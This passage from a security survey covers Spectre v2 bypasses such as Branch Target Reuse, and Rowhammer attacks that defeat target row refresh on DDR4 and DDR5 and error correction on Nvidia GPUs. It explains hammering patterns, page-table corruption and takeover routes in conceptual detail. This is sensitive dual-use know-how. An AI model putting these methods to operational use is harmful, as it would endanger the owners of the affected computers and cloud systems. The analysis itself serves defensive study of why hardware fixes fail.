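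A fix would be difficult on older Intel chips. If the kernel ran the software loop again after each interrupt, the history would be the same every time, which would probably make the wrong predictions more regular. On newer chips, the history barrier that Intel introduced after Training Solo should prevent the attack, judging by Intel's description, so Intel could at least have recommended it for those chips.

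### Branch Target Reuse, September 2026

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Browsers use one for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for BPF programs. When the generated code is no longer needed, the compiler can delete it and put new code at the same addresses. The processor ensures that the old instructions do not take effect, but VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that the processor may keep its predictions about them. VUSec, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, worked on the attack with the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy.

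A leftover prediction sends transient execution to the place where the old code began, which may now be in the middle of the new code. This can bypass the checks that JIT compilers often insert just before each memory access to make untrusted programs safe. Canella and colleagues had raised the same objection in 2020 to a proposed Spectre defence, whose barriers an attacker could avoid by jumping directly to the memory access. Starting in the middle can also change the meaning of the code. On Intel processors, the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading, so a harmless constant stored by the compiler can be read as instructions.

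The attack breaks the assumption that execution enters generated code only at its proper beginning. Isolating the kernel from user programs does not stop the Linux attack, because the old and new code both run inside the kernel.

VUSec built two complete attacks on Linux systems with Intel processors. Both attacks use classic BPF, so a system that denies eBPF to ordinary users is still exposed. According to Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory*, widely used software such as Docker and Chrome relies on classic BPF. The first attack bypassed all enabled protections and leaked 8 bytes per second. The researchers followed the kernel's own records to the right program and recovered the hash of the administrator's password without reading much else. The second attack also worked against an optional protection that disguises constants in the generated code.

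The results for other JIT compilers were weaker. In SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, predictions survived on Intel chips after the code was replaced. VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second but did not build a complete attack on the browser. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, the researchers could in principle skip the safety check, but in their experiments GraalVM's own activity erased the predictions too early for them to be used. The researchers do not think this obstacle is fundamental. They observed the underlying processor behaviour on every Intel, AMD and Arm chip they tested.

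The hardware vendors acknowledged the findings but said that defences already existed and that software developers should apply them. Linux now issues the predictor barrier on all cores when a BPF program reuses memory where another has run, and tries to avoid such reuse. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that these changes entered the kernel in July, about two months before the embargo ended. Oracle randomises the location of generated code. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered using the barrier but prioritised site isolation, which keeps different websites in separate processes.

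AMD took responsibility for a fix for TONTOU. With Branch Target Reuse, the processors stay unchanged and the developers of every JIT compiler have to address the problem themselves, so further attacks on compilers that nobody has examined yet would not be surprising.

### Whether the easy attacks are used up

The bypasses of Spectre v2 support two readings. The first is that eight years of attacks show nobody removed the cause. Processors still act on predicted destinations before they know the real ones, and the cancelled work still leaves traces. The best evidence is an exception that Trujillo and Yan point out. Newer AMD processors no longer predict indirect jumps and calls in the kernel at all, so the researchers had only returns left to attack on AMD chips, and AMD had replaced one partial fix for returns with another.

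On the second reading, the many conditions that some later attacks require suggest that researchers have used up the easy attacks. TONTOU, for example, has to hit a gap of two instructions. If this reading is right, recent attacks should leak data more slowly than early ones such as Spectre variant 1, which Google Project Zero reported in 2018 could read kernel memory at around 2,000 bytes per second.

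| Published | Attack | Processor | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Spectre variant 1 | Intel Haswell | About 2,000 |
| 2024 | Native BHI | Intel | 3,500 |
| 2025 | VMScape | AMD Zen 4 | 32 |
| August 2026 | TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Intel | 8 |

The complete attacks of 2025 and 2026 in the table are more than a hundred times slower than Native BHI. But Native BHI was faster than the attack from 2018, so speeds have not declined steadily, and the evidence for the recent drop comes from three attacks against different targets.

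The figure for Branch Target Reuse is also uncertain. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives "expected" rates of 5.7 kilobytes per second on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and 5.4 on Lion Cove, roughly 700 times what VUSec reports for its exploit. TechRadar does not explain how these rates relate to the speed of a complete attack, and they may describe the leak under favourable conditions, without the work of finding a particular secret. RIDL had a similar gap between the speed of its channel and the time needed to recover a password. VUSec's figure is the better guide to what the demonstrated attack achieves, but TechRadar's rates, if correct, would remove much of the apparent decline.

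Slow attacks are weak evidence that few remain, because the speed of a known attack does not measure how hard it will be to find the next bypass. TONTOU is slow largely because AMD's fix, safe RET, leaves only a tiny gap in which a timer rarely expires. Another protection, which restricts where indirect branches can land, similarly slowed Native BHI. In a case study on a 13th-generation Intel processor, the attack could still leak data, but only at 18 bytes per second.

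The conditions an attack requires are also an unreliable guide, because later research can remove them, as Native BHI removed the need for eBPF. Branch Target Reuse requires an attacker who can already run a program on the machine, but so did the 2018 attacks, and ordinary programs on standard Linux systems can use the kernel feature it exploits. Both 2026 attacks are too slow to copy a computer's entire memory but fast enough to steal a password hash, which may be all an attacker needs.

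## Target row refresh on DDR4 memory and three attacks that defeated it

Memory vendors responded to Rowhammer on DDR4 chips by adding target row refresh (TRR), which is meant to refresh a threatened row before its bits change. As with Spectre v2, the response did not remove the cause, and activity in nearby rows could still disturb a chip's cells. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published three attacks that defeated TRR. TRRespass used more rows than TRR could track, Half-Double reached rows that TRR did not protect, and Blacksmith used irregular patterns that TRR did not detect.

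### How target row refresh works

Computer makers first responded to Rowhammer with a simpler measure, doubling the refresh rate, but this did not stop every attack. Intel then built a defence into the memory controllers of some server processors. This defence needed the number of activations a module could tolerate, so modules began to carry that information in a small chip that the computer reads when it starts. A vendor can enter a number or mark the module "untested" or "unlimited". "Unlimited" amounts to a claim that the module is not vulnerable to Rowhammer.

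Of the 42 DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues collected for TRRespass, 40 carried the value "unlimited". The consumer processors they examined had no Rowhammer defence in the memory controller, presumably because Intel considered it unnecessary once vendors advertised protected modules. An ordinary PC's protection against Rowhammer therefore depended entirely on mechanisms inside the memory chips. Vendors kept the designs secret, and even their largest customers had to trust their claims.

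TRR turned out to be a common name for several different designs. Frigo and colleagues describe them all in terms of two parts:

- The sampler observes which rows the computer activates and picks out suspected aggressor rows, the ones whose heavy use could disturb their neighbours.
- The inhibitor refreshes the neighbours of those rows, the potential victims.

A bank, the section of a chip in which only one row can be open at a time, has tens of thousands of rows. Counting every row's activations exactly would take a lot of hardware, so the sampler stores only a few rows and estimates which ones are being activated heavily. The inhibitor has little time for extra refreshes. The memory controller sends a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds and then sends the chip no other commands for a short fixed period. The inhibitor has to fit any extra refreshes into that period, alongside the scheduled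 ones.

### A tracker with room for four rows

A simplified example shows why limited storage matters. Suppose a tracker can store four aggressor rows and, after each refresh command, refreshes the neighbours of one of them, taking the four in turn. Suppose also that a bit flips once a neighbouring row has been activated 50,000 times without a refresh in between. A program can activate a row in one bank about every 45 nanoseconds, or about 170 times between refresh commands and 1.4 million times in the usual 64-millisecond refresh interval. The aggressor rows are far apart, so each has its own neighbours.

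- With two aggressor rows, the tracker stores both. It refreshes the neighbours of each after every second command, when the program has made only about 350 activations in total. No bits flip.
- With four, each row has to wait for every fourth command, or about 700 activations. That is still far too few.
- With five, the tracker has no room for the last row. The program can activate each row 280,000 times in 64 milliseconds, and the neighbours of the fifth row receive only their scheduled refresh at the end of that time. They lose bits long before it comes.

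Real trackers replace their entries, so the same row is not always unprotected. But an attack succeeds if one row's neighbours go long enough without an extra refresh.

The number of rows the attacker can use is limited because they all share the 1.4 million activations. With 28 rows, each gets 50,000, which is just enough in the example. If the cells could withstand 139,000 activations, as in the most sensitive DDR3 module that Kim and colleagues studied closely, the attacker could use only ten rows. With weaker cells, each row needs fewer activations, so the attacker can use more rows to fill the tracker.

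### TRRespass and the 42 modules that passed every known test

One of the 42 modules had a tracker much like the one in the example. Frigo and colleagues connected it to a programmable memory controller, which let them send or withhold individual refresh commands. In each of ten rounds, they activated two aggressor rows thousands of times and then sent a chosen number of refresh commands. Without any refresh commands, 2,866 bits flipped. One command per round reduced this to a single bit, and two or more prevented all flips.

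The researchers then added aggressor rows. With more than four, refresh commands after the fourth gave no further protection, and bits still flipped in some victim rows. The researchers concluded that the tracker could hold four rows. When they returned to the normal refresh rate and used five aggressor rows, bits flipped.

A module from another vendor required at least seven aggressor rows. Its tracker seemed to record only the first few activations after each refresh command, and whether the attack worked also depended on the rows' addresses. Analyzing every design this way would have taken too long, so the researchers wrote TRRespass, a fuzzer (a program that tries many random inputs and records those that cause a failure). It varied the number and positions of the aggressor rows and ran on an ordinary PC, without information about the module's design.

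Before using it, they tried the three standard Rowhammer patterns on all 42 modules. The first uses aggressor rows that lie apart from each other, each disturbing its own neighbours. The second uses aggressor rows on both sides of the victim, and the third uses a single row. None of the patterns flipped a bit. Others had reported errors on DDR4, but on earlier chips, and industry contacts confirmed that some of those chips had shipped with TRR disabled.

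TRRespass then ran different patterns on the same 42 modules for more than six hours each and flipped bits on 13 of them. Eleven of the 13 carried the value "unlimited". The first test had shown that TRR could handle three familiar kinds of pattern, but the vendors had claimed much more than that.

The 13 modules came from all three major vendors, which together held about 95% of the market. Three or four aggressor rows were enough to flip bits on one vendor's modules, while two modules from another vendor were most vulnerable to a pattern with 19. Every vulnerable module had at least two effective patterns, so blocking one pattern would not have fixed any of them. A simplified version of the fuzzer also flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones.

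With the new patterns, older attacks worked again. On the most vulnerable module, the researchers needed 2.3 seconds to find a bit they could use to take control of the kernel. But on the two modules they tried from one vendor, too few bits flipped for any of the three attacks to work. Doubling the refresh rate did not reliably prevent errors, which still occurred on at least three modules.

Frigo and colleagues warn that finding effective patterns for the other 29 modules might only take more time or a better search strategy. TRR also seemed to be improving. On a 2018 module from the vendor of the four-row tracker, the best pattern flipped 694 bits, compared with about 190,000 on the older module, and each refresh command now protected several victims.

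SMASH, published in 2021, used JavaScript to run patterns with many aggressor rows. It was mainly a transferred attack. It let a malicious website use a method that had previously required a program on the machine, but in later tests its patterns did not increase the number of modules on which TRR could be defeated.

### Weaker cells behind a better test result

DDR4 cells had become more vulnerable than DDR3 cells, even though the 42 DDR4 modules looked far safer in the standard tests than the DDR3 modules of 2014. On two of the DDR4 modules, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits with about 45,000 activations of each row beside the victim, compared with about 139,000 on DDR3.

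The comparison is not exact, because the DDR3 test disturbed the victim row from one side and the new pattern disturbed it from both. But even the combined activations from both sides total only 90,000. On the module with the four-row tracker, with refresh turned off, bits began to flip after 50,000 total activations. The stronger effect of disturbing a row from both sides may explain part of the difference, but the measurements still fit the wider trend towards weaker cells that Mutlu later described.

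The standard tests could not reveal this, because an absence of bit flips can mean either that the cells are strong or that TRR refreshed them in time. Telling the two apart requires turning TRR off, which Frigo and colleagues did by withholding refresh commands. Their result meant that any pattern TRR failed to catch would do more damage than on older memory.

### Half-Double and the assumption of distance one

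TRRespass exploited the sampler's limited storage, whereas Half-Double exploited the fact that the inhibitor refreshes only the rows directly beside an aggressor. In 2014 Kim and colleagues left open whether hammering a row could disturb rows farther away, but the designers of many later defences assumed that it disturbed only adjacent rows.

Google's *Introducing Half-Double* (2021) reported that Rowhammer can affect memory two rows away. Among three consecutive rows, A, B and C, a very large number of activations of A, combined with only a few dozen of B, can flip bits in C. Activating B appears to carry the disturbance from A to C.

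TRR can supply the activations of B by itself, because refreshing a row is physically the same as activating it. When TRR detects heavy use of A, it refreshes B to protect it, and each refresh slightly disturbs C. TRR does not refresh C because it is two rows away from A.

*Half-Double*, the full paper by Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, tests this explanation. The researchers used a system on which they could turn off all refreshes for short periods. With refreshes off, heavily activating the far rows, two away from the victim, produced hardly any errors. When they added occasional activations of the near rows to imitate TRR, the errors returned. As a control, they kept these occasional activations but replaced the far rows with unrelated ones. The errors then disappeared at a point where the full pattern still caused them, so the near rows alone could not explain the effect.

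They confirmed this on a DDR4 module from 2020, with a programmable controller and 32 victim rows:

| Activations two rows away | Activations next to the victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 950,016 | 256 | Errors in all 32 rows |
| None | 18,000 | Errors in 1 row |
| None | 36,000 | Errors in all 32 rows |
| 4,000,000 | None | 1 error |

The combined pattern fits into one 64-millisecond refresh interval. Four million activations of the far rows alone take about four times as long, so they would not flip a bit under normal conditions. Activating adjacent rows 18,000 times was enough to flip a bit, which is further evidence that memory cells have grown weaker.

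Kogler and colleagues point out that Half-Double works even if TRR identifies every aggressor row and protects all its immediate neighbours, so giving the sampler more storage would not stop it. On one Chromebook, they found no bit flips with patterns of up to 20 aggressor rows, but Half-Double flipped 956 bits in the same time as one of those patterns took. The laptop would have passed a test based on TRRespass, just as the 42 modules had passed the standard tests.

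The paper gives no reliable estimate of how common the weakness is. The researchers found it in 7 of 13 memory parts, in one case only after they doubled the time between refreshes. One module showed no effect even though they had full control over it. For the remaining five parts, in phones and PCs, they could not tell whether the memory resisted the attack or they had misjudged which rows were adjacent.

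In a demonstration on a Chromebook with TRR and error-correcting memory, an ordinary program used the effect to gain access to the whole memory in less than 45 minutes on average. The program used a Spectre attack on itself to check, without crashing, whether a bit had flipped in the right place.

Half-Double is a fix bypass, and arguably also a same-cause variant, because it produces the known electrical effect through rows that nobody had treated as dangerous. Kogler and colleagues suggest, as a short-term remedy, also refreshing rows two away from an aggressor. That would stop the published attack, but it would still protect rows only up to a fixed distance, and Google considers effects beyond two rows conceivable as cells shrink. Because some of the researchers had contracts with vendors, the paper could not describe the vendors' repairs.

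### Blacksmith and irregular patterns

According to *BLACKSMITH*, by Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, all the earlier patterns also activated their aggressor rows equally often. This gives every row as many activations as possible, which made sense when cells could withstand many activations. But it also makes the aggressors easy for the sampler to catch, because the most frequently activated rows stand out. When cells are weaker, an attacker can activate the important rows less often and at less predictable times.

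Making the access patterns irregular was not enough on its own. In a first experiment on 40 DDR4 modules, random patterns flipped bits on 15 and uniform patterns on 14. Random, uniform and mixed patterns together flipped bits on 20. Some modules failed only under irregular patterns, and three failed only under uniform ones. A purely random search covers almost none of the possible irregular patterns because there are so many.

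The researchers therefore looked for features that effective patterns shared. On one module, the tracker recorded activations only at certain moments, so timing within the refresh cycle mattered. On another, aggressor rows had to be very active for a while and then rest, with a pattern longer than the gap between two refresh commands. Blacksmith, the fuzzer they built from these findings, arranges the rows in small groups and varies three properties of each group:

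- Frequency is how often the group recurs in the pattern.
- Phase is when it first appears.
- Amplitude is how many times in succession the program activates it.

The combinations produce rows with very different activation timing. Some cause the tracker to pick the wrong rows while others disturb the victim, and the fuzzer does not have to assign these roles in advance. In one of the best patterns, the rows that caused the errors were not the ones with the longest run of activations.

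Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 modules. For comparison, Jattke and colleagues ran TRRespass on the same modules, and it succeeded on 15.

| Modules | Patterns | Modules with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 42 modules of Frigo and colleagues | Standard | 0 |
| The same 42 | TRRespass | 13 |
| 40 modules of Jattke and colleagues | TRRespass | 15 |
| The same 40 | Blacksmith | 40 |

The results of 13 out of 42 and 40 out of 40 come from different sets of modules, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of better patterns with any difference between the modules. The evidence comes from comparisons within each set, where only the patterns changed. TRRespass succeeded on similar shares of both sets, 31% and 38%, so the second set does not appear to have been unusually vulnerable.

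Blacksmith also flipped bits on 16 of 19 chips of LPDDR4X, a low-power memory used in phones. The researchers examined one of the three chips that had resisted. Its TRR refreshed victim rows at regular times, with occasional longer gaps. They built a pattern by hand to fit those gaps, and it flipped bits. Blacksmith had found no flips on this chip because its search settings did not let a row stay active long enough to produce such a pattern.

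Still, the number of errors varied widely between modules. In a test of 256 megabytes per module, the best pattern flipped 14 bits on one module and 138,601 on another. Seven modules had no errors usable in any of three known attacks. Fifteen modules had bits usable in the most demanding of the attacks. TRR therefore made attacks considerably harder on some modules, but did not provide the complete protection that vendors had advertised.

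### Why the regular patterns had understated the exposure

A Rowhammer error requires both a weak cell and an access pattern that gets past TRR. Before TRR, only the cell mattered, so testers chose regular patterns that disturbed a row as strongly as possible. Those patterns were also the easiest for TRR's tracker to detect, so testers who kept using them were checking the case that TRR handled best.

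Vendors were better placed to notice this. A company that builds a tracker with four entries knows to test five rows, and it can turn the tracker off to see how weak the cells are. Outsiders had to find the number of entries by experiment. Jattke and colleagues estimated that the trackers in their modules held between 4 and 28 rows, though their method tends to overestimate.

Secrecy about how target row refresh worked made it harder for customers to judge the protection but did little to stop fuzzers. After the researchers reported Blacksmith, a fourth vendor asked them to test its memory, which they had never studied. The first errors appeared after about 13 minutes on one device, 28 minutes on another and 3 hours 43 minutes on a third.

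The researchers began disclosure in early 2021 and published in November. None of the companies they contacted told them how it planned to fix the problem, though major companies had already begun testing their devices with Blacksmith. Jattke and colleagues argue that a defence with firm guarantees must account for every activation. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls TRR "not foolproof" and describes work with the standards body JEDEC on a replacement that counts activations instead of estimating them.

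## Rowhammer on DDR5 and on graphics memory, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2021, Blacksmith had flipped bits on every DDR4 module in a sample of 40. Researchers then turned to DDR5, the next generation of ordinary memory, and to GDDR6, which many graphics cards use. Both are forms of DRAM, so they probably shared the physical weakness that Rowhammer exploits. It was less clear whether the known attacks could get past their defences.

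### DDR5: from one module in ten to fifteen out of fifteen

DDR5 chips contain a newer form of target row refresh (TRR). They also store a few check bits with the data, which let them repair a single wrong bit before the data leave the chip. The DDR5 standard adds refresh management, a command that gives a heavily used part of the memory extra time for refreshes. However, *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites recent studies showing that the memory controllers of DDR5 processors do not use this command, although the modules advertise support for it.

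Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues made the first attempt to attack DDR5 in *ZenHammer* (2024), a study of computers with AMD processors. An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, and AMD arranges them differently from Intel, whose machines most earlier attacks had targeted. The researchers therefore worked out AMD's arrangement first. They then flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules. Either DDR5 resisted Rowhammer much better than DDR4, or patterns developed for DDR4 did not work well against the new defence.

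*Phoenix*, by Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, supports the second explanation for at least one vendor. The team disclosed the attack in September 2025 and published the paper in 2026. They studied TRR in SK Hynix modules and found that it samples only lightly in some refresh intervals, the periods between two refresh commands. An attacker who concentrates the important activations in those intervals can avoid detection. The cycle of heavy and light sampling is long, so the activation pattern has to stay in step with thousands of refresh commands, and missing one would shift everything after it. Phoenix detects a missed refresh and realigns the pattern.

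Phoenix flipped bits on all 15 SK Hynix modules tested, and in the fastest case the researchers gained full control of a computer in 109 seconds. It is a fix bypass, because only its method of getting past the defence is new.

As a stopgap, the researchers tripled the refresh rate, which stopped the bit flips on their test machines but slowed standard benchmarks by 8.4%. Doubling the rate had not been enough on DDR3 or DDR4, so tripling it may work only until someone finds a more efficient hammering pattern.

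All 15 modules came from SK Hynix and the test machines all used one family of AMD processors, so the result is strong evidence against SK Hynix's version of TRR but provides little evidence about Samsung's and Micron's. ZenHammer used general patterns on a mixed set of modules, while Phoenix used patterns designed for the defence it was attacking, so the result does not mean that DDR5 became weaker between the two studies.

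### Eight bit flips on a graphics card

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of small tasks in parallel and usually has its own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It targeted Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

The main difficulty was activating rows fast enough. A read from memory takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, compared with about 60 on a CPU, and GDDR6 refreshes its rows more often. A simple program could therefore activate rows only about 100,000 times before every row had been refreshed. The researchers increased this to nearly 500,000 by running many threads in parallel. Nvidia does not disclose how addresses correspond to rows, so the researchers inferred this from small differences in read times.

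GPUHammer used methods from DDR4 attacks to get past the memory's built-in defence. It activated many rows, as in TRRespass, and aligned the pattern with the refresh commands, as in SMASH. This produced eight bit flips across the four banks tested on an Nvidia RTX A6000, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Lin and colleagues flipped a single bit in the stored parameters of each of five image-recognition models, and accuracy fell by 56% to 80%. But the attacker had to share the graphics card with the victim, and error correction had to be off. The team informed Nvidia in January 2025, and in July the company recommended turning on error correction. This looked sufficient because so few flips were known. According to Hu and colleagues, the low number had also led to the conclusion that graphics memory was highly resistant to Rowhammer.

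### Three takeovers in April 2026

By April 2026, three separate teams had developed attacks that did more than corrupt data. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GDDRHammer and GeForge, which were followed on 3 April by GPUBreach. The GPUHammer group at the University of Toronto took part in GPUBreach.

Hu and colleagues tested whether GPUHammer's results came from an unusual card. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of the eight cards they tested from Nvidia's newer Ada generation. On one of their A6000s, GPUHammer's code produced 11 flips in four banks. Their own method produced 379 in the same banks, so most of the increase came from the method.

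Part of the improvement came from activating the rows on both sides of the victim, a standard technique on ordinary memory. At first this made the attack less effective, probably because TRR had twice as many chances to detect it. The researchers then found that TRR on this card mainly sampled activations early in each refresh interval. When they moved the activations of the two neighboring rows to the end of the interval, bits flipped after about 8,500 activations, compared with about 13,000 when they activated a row on only one side.

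An attacker can use bit flips in graphics memory to take over the computer. A GPU has its own page tables, and a field in each entry shows whether the address refers to the card's memory or the computer's main memory. One flipped bit can redirect an entry to another page table, which the attacker's program can then edit. The program changes the field in that table to gain access to main memory. In 100 trials, the attack took 63.2 seconds on average, not counting the earlier search for a suitable bit.

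GeForge corrupts the page directory, one level above the page tables. Wan emphasises in *GeForge* that one bit flip is enough. Schneier on Security reports 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, which GPUHammer had not covered, and 202 on the A6000.

GDDRHammer and GeForge could reach main memory only if the computer's IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device can access, was off. TechRadar notes that most systems leave it off by default. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. One of its developers told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack first corrupts the GPU's page tables and then exploits bugs in Nvidia's driver. Those bugs belong to a different vulnerability class, so fixing them would block this route to main memory but would not prevent the bit flips.

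### GPUThor and the return of irregular patterns

All the GPU attacks so far had activated the important rows about as often as the decoy rows, which serve only to distract TRR. Blacksmith had flipped far more bits on DDR4 with non-uniform patterns. Hu and colleagues tried this on GPUs by activating the important rows several times per refresh interval, but got fewer flips. They suggested that the short interval left too little room for decoys. Patterns spread over two intervals did no better than their best one-interval pattern, so they concluded that activating each important row once per interval worked best.

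Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed in August that the strategy had only been the best among those tried. They identified two obstacles:

- GPUs combine memory requests to save time. If threads in the same group repeatedly read from one row, the memory may activate that row only once. An irregular pattern can therefore become regular before it reaches the memory. The researchers suspect that this happened to GeForge, whose developers had described its pattern as non-uniform. Distributing the reads across different groups avoids the problem.
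- Earlier work had assumed that TRR acts in every refresh interval. On these cards it seems to act only about once in 72 intervals. A pattern that covers several intervals has room for frequent activations of the important rows and for enough decoys.

Overcoming the first obstacle alone increased flips by only about half. By also using longer patterns, GPUThor activated the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer. The table shows the flips each attack produced with error correction off, as compiled in the GPUThor paper.

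| Attack | Published | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

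The paper's headline figure, up to 23,500 times as many flips as before, compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000, and the A5000 is more vulnerable to both attacks. When the researchers ran both methods on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. GPUThor's highest rate is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that Blacksmith reached on DDR4.

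GPUThor's better hammering pattern, like Blacksmith's, revealed how vulnerable the hardware already was. In the GPUThor tests, the first bits flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations, close to the figure Hu and colleagues had measured for hammering from one side, so the memory cells had not become weaker. On the A6000, the time needed to find a usable bit and take over the computer fell from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about one minute.

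### Why error correction failed

The A6000 appears to protect every 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. This code can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different place, in which case the card flips a correct bit and reports no problem.

Error correction therefore works as long as two flips rarely fall into the same 16 bytes. If flips land at random, the expected number of such pairs is about n²/2N, where n is the number of flips and N is the number of 16-byte blocks. The four banks tested on the A6000 contain about 33.5 million blocks. GPUHammer's method produced 22 flips in them, so the chance of even one pair was less than one in 100,000. For GPUThor's 57,247 flips, the formula gives about 49 pairs, and the researchers counted 53. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so a hundred times as many flips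 produce about ten thousand times as many pairs.

Nvidia's advice was thus reasonable for the attack known in July 2025, but it depended on nobody finding a much better one. There was reason to expect that someone would, because researchers had defeated error correction on DDR3 in 2019 and on DDR4 servers in 2025, and Hu and colleagues had already called error correction a stopgap for GPUs.

The GPUThor team confirmed the weakness on an A6000 with error correction on. In four banks they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one per hour, and one that it repaired wrongly without reporting a problem. Both kinds of error could give an attacker control of the computer:

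- After a detected error, the card stops all programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds. In that time, a program can use a corrupted page-table entry to reach main memory. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places. This route requires the IOMMU to be off.
- The wrongly repaired error did not stop the program at all. Combined with the method from GPUBreach, it worked even with the IOMMU on.

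Error correction still made the attack much harder. Finding suitable bits without triggering an alarm took about four days, although the final attack took less than two minutes. The attacker also needed exclusive use of the card. An administrator who watches the card's error counts may notice an attack, but the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the attacker can read it too. The team could test error correction on only one card because their cloud provider did not let them turn it on for the others.

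An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service needs less preparation. Every detected error forces a reset, which takes up to 20 minutes in a data centre. In the tests, the A6000 marked itself as defective within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues warn that dishonest owners could use this to claim free replacements.

The GPUThor researchers informed Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and kept the attack secret until 25 August at the company's request. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, Nvidia published a security notice on 21 August. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that GPUThor had neither a CVE number nor a patch. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November 2026, which will make it easier both to test other cards and to attack them. They themselves used the previously published GPUBreach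 code for their takeover experiments with error correction off.

### How old methods shortened the path

Most of the important steps on graphics cards had a precedent on ordinary memory.

| Technique | Earlier use on ordinary memory | First use in these GPU attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Many rows to overload TRR | TRRespass, 2020 | GPUHammer, 2025 |
| Alignment with refresh commands | SMASH, 2021 | GPUHammer, 2025 |
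| Hammering from both sides | Attacks on DDR3 | GDDRHammer, 2026 |
| Corrupting page tables | Attacks on DDR3 | GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, 2026 |
| Irregular patterns | Blacksmith, 2021 | GPUThor, 2026 |

The new work was mainly in adapting these techniques. Researchers had to find out which rows were adjacent, how to read quickly enough and how to stop the GPU from combining requests. Such problems can delay an attack for years, but solving them does not reveal a new cause of bit flips.

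Once the first attack on graphics memory had appeared, progress was faster than on ordinary memory, particularly against error correction:

| Memory | First published bit flips | First takeover of a computer | Error correction defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 2014 | 2015 | 2019 |
| DDR4 with TRR | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 |
| DDR5 | 2024 | 2025 | 2024, inside the chip |
| GDDR6 | July 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |

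Defeating error correction took about five years on both DDR3 and protected DDR4, but only 13 months on GDDR6. On GDDR6, a takeover followed the first bit flips by about nine months, about as long as on DDR3. The DDR5 dates are harder to compare because the chips correct errors by default, so even ZenHammer's few bit flips had got past that protection.

The interval on GDDR6 was short partly because the attacks started late. Nvidia had already released the Ada generation when researchers published the first bit flips on the older A6000. The memory was vulnerable before then, but the burst began only when someone adapted the attack. No GPU attacks had been published before July 2025, so the number of published attacks was a poor measure of the risk.

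The GPU attacks were transferred from other types of memory, and their results are evidence that the known cause also affects GDDR6. Other products with the same kind of memory also need testing, using the best available patterns rather than the first ones that worked.

The cards on which GPUThor flipped no bits are harder to interpret. They were an RTX 3080 Mobile, an A10, several Ada cards and an A30, which uses a different type of memory. The 3080 Mobile and the A10 have the same GPU chip designs as the vulnerable cards, so GPU design alone does not explain the difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cards may have a different form of TRR or may not be vulnerable at all. Frigo and colleagues could distinguish these two cases on DDR4 with a programmable memory controller, but the GPUHammer team noted that no open test equipment of this kind existed for GDDR6.

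## Why one disclosure is followed by many

On GDDR6 graphics memory, researchers went from the first bit flips to defeating error correction in 13 months, although the cells had not become weaker. How quickly variants appear must therefore depend on more than the hardware. Classifications, automatic search, and the money and attention that follow a disclosure all help researchers find flaws faster, and narrow fixes leave more flaws to find. Embargoes affect only when findings are published, but they can make steady discoveries look like a burst.

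### Gaps in a classification

Researchers at first often named a new attack after one it resembled, which could hide its cause. For example, "Spectre variant 1.2" gets past the page-table bit that marks a page as read-only. It exploits a fault, as Meltdown does, rather than a wrong prediction. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2019) arranged the known attacks in a tree by cause and reclassified this one as a Meltdown-type attack.

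The tree first separates wrong predictions, which lead to Spectre-type attacks, from faults, which lead to Meltdown-type attacks. Each side then divides further:

- Spectre-type attacks divide by the predictor that goes wrong. It may predict the direction of a branch, its destination, a return address, or whether a read depends on an earlier write. For the first three, the tree also distinguishes how the attacker trains the predictor. The training can take place in the victim's process or in another one, and it can use a branch at the same address as the victim's or one elsewhere that shares its predictor entry. This gives four training strategies.
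- Meltdown-type attacks divide by the kind of fault, and page faults divide again by the page-table bit that causes them.

The tree does not classify attacks by how the secret gets out of the processor or where the attacker is, so NetSpectre, which works over a network, does not count as a separate variant.

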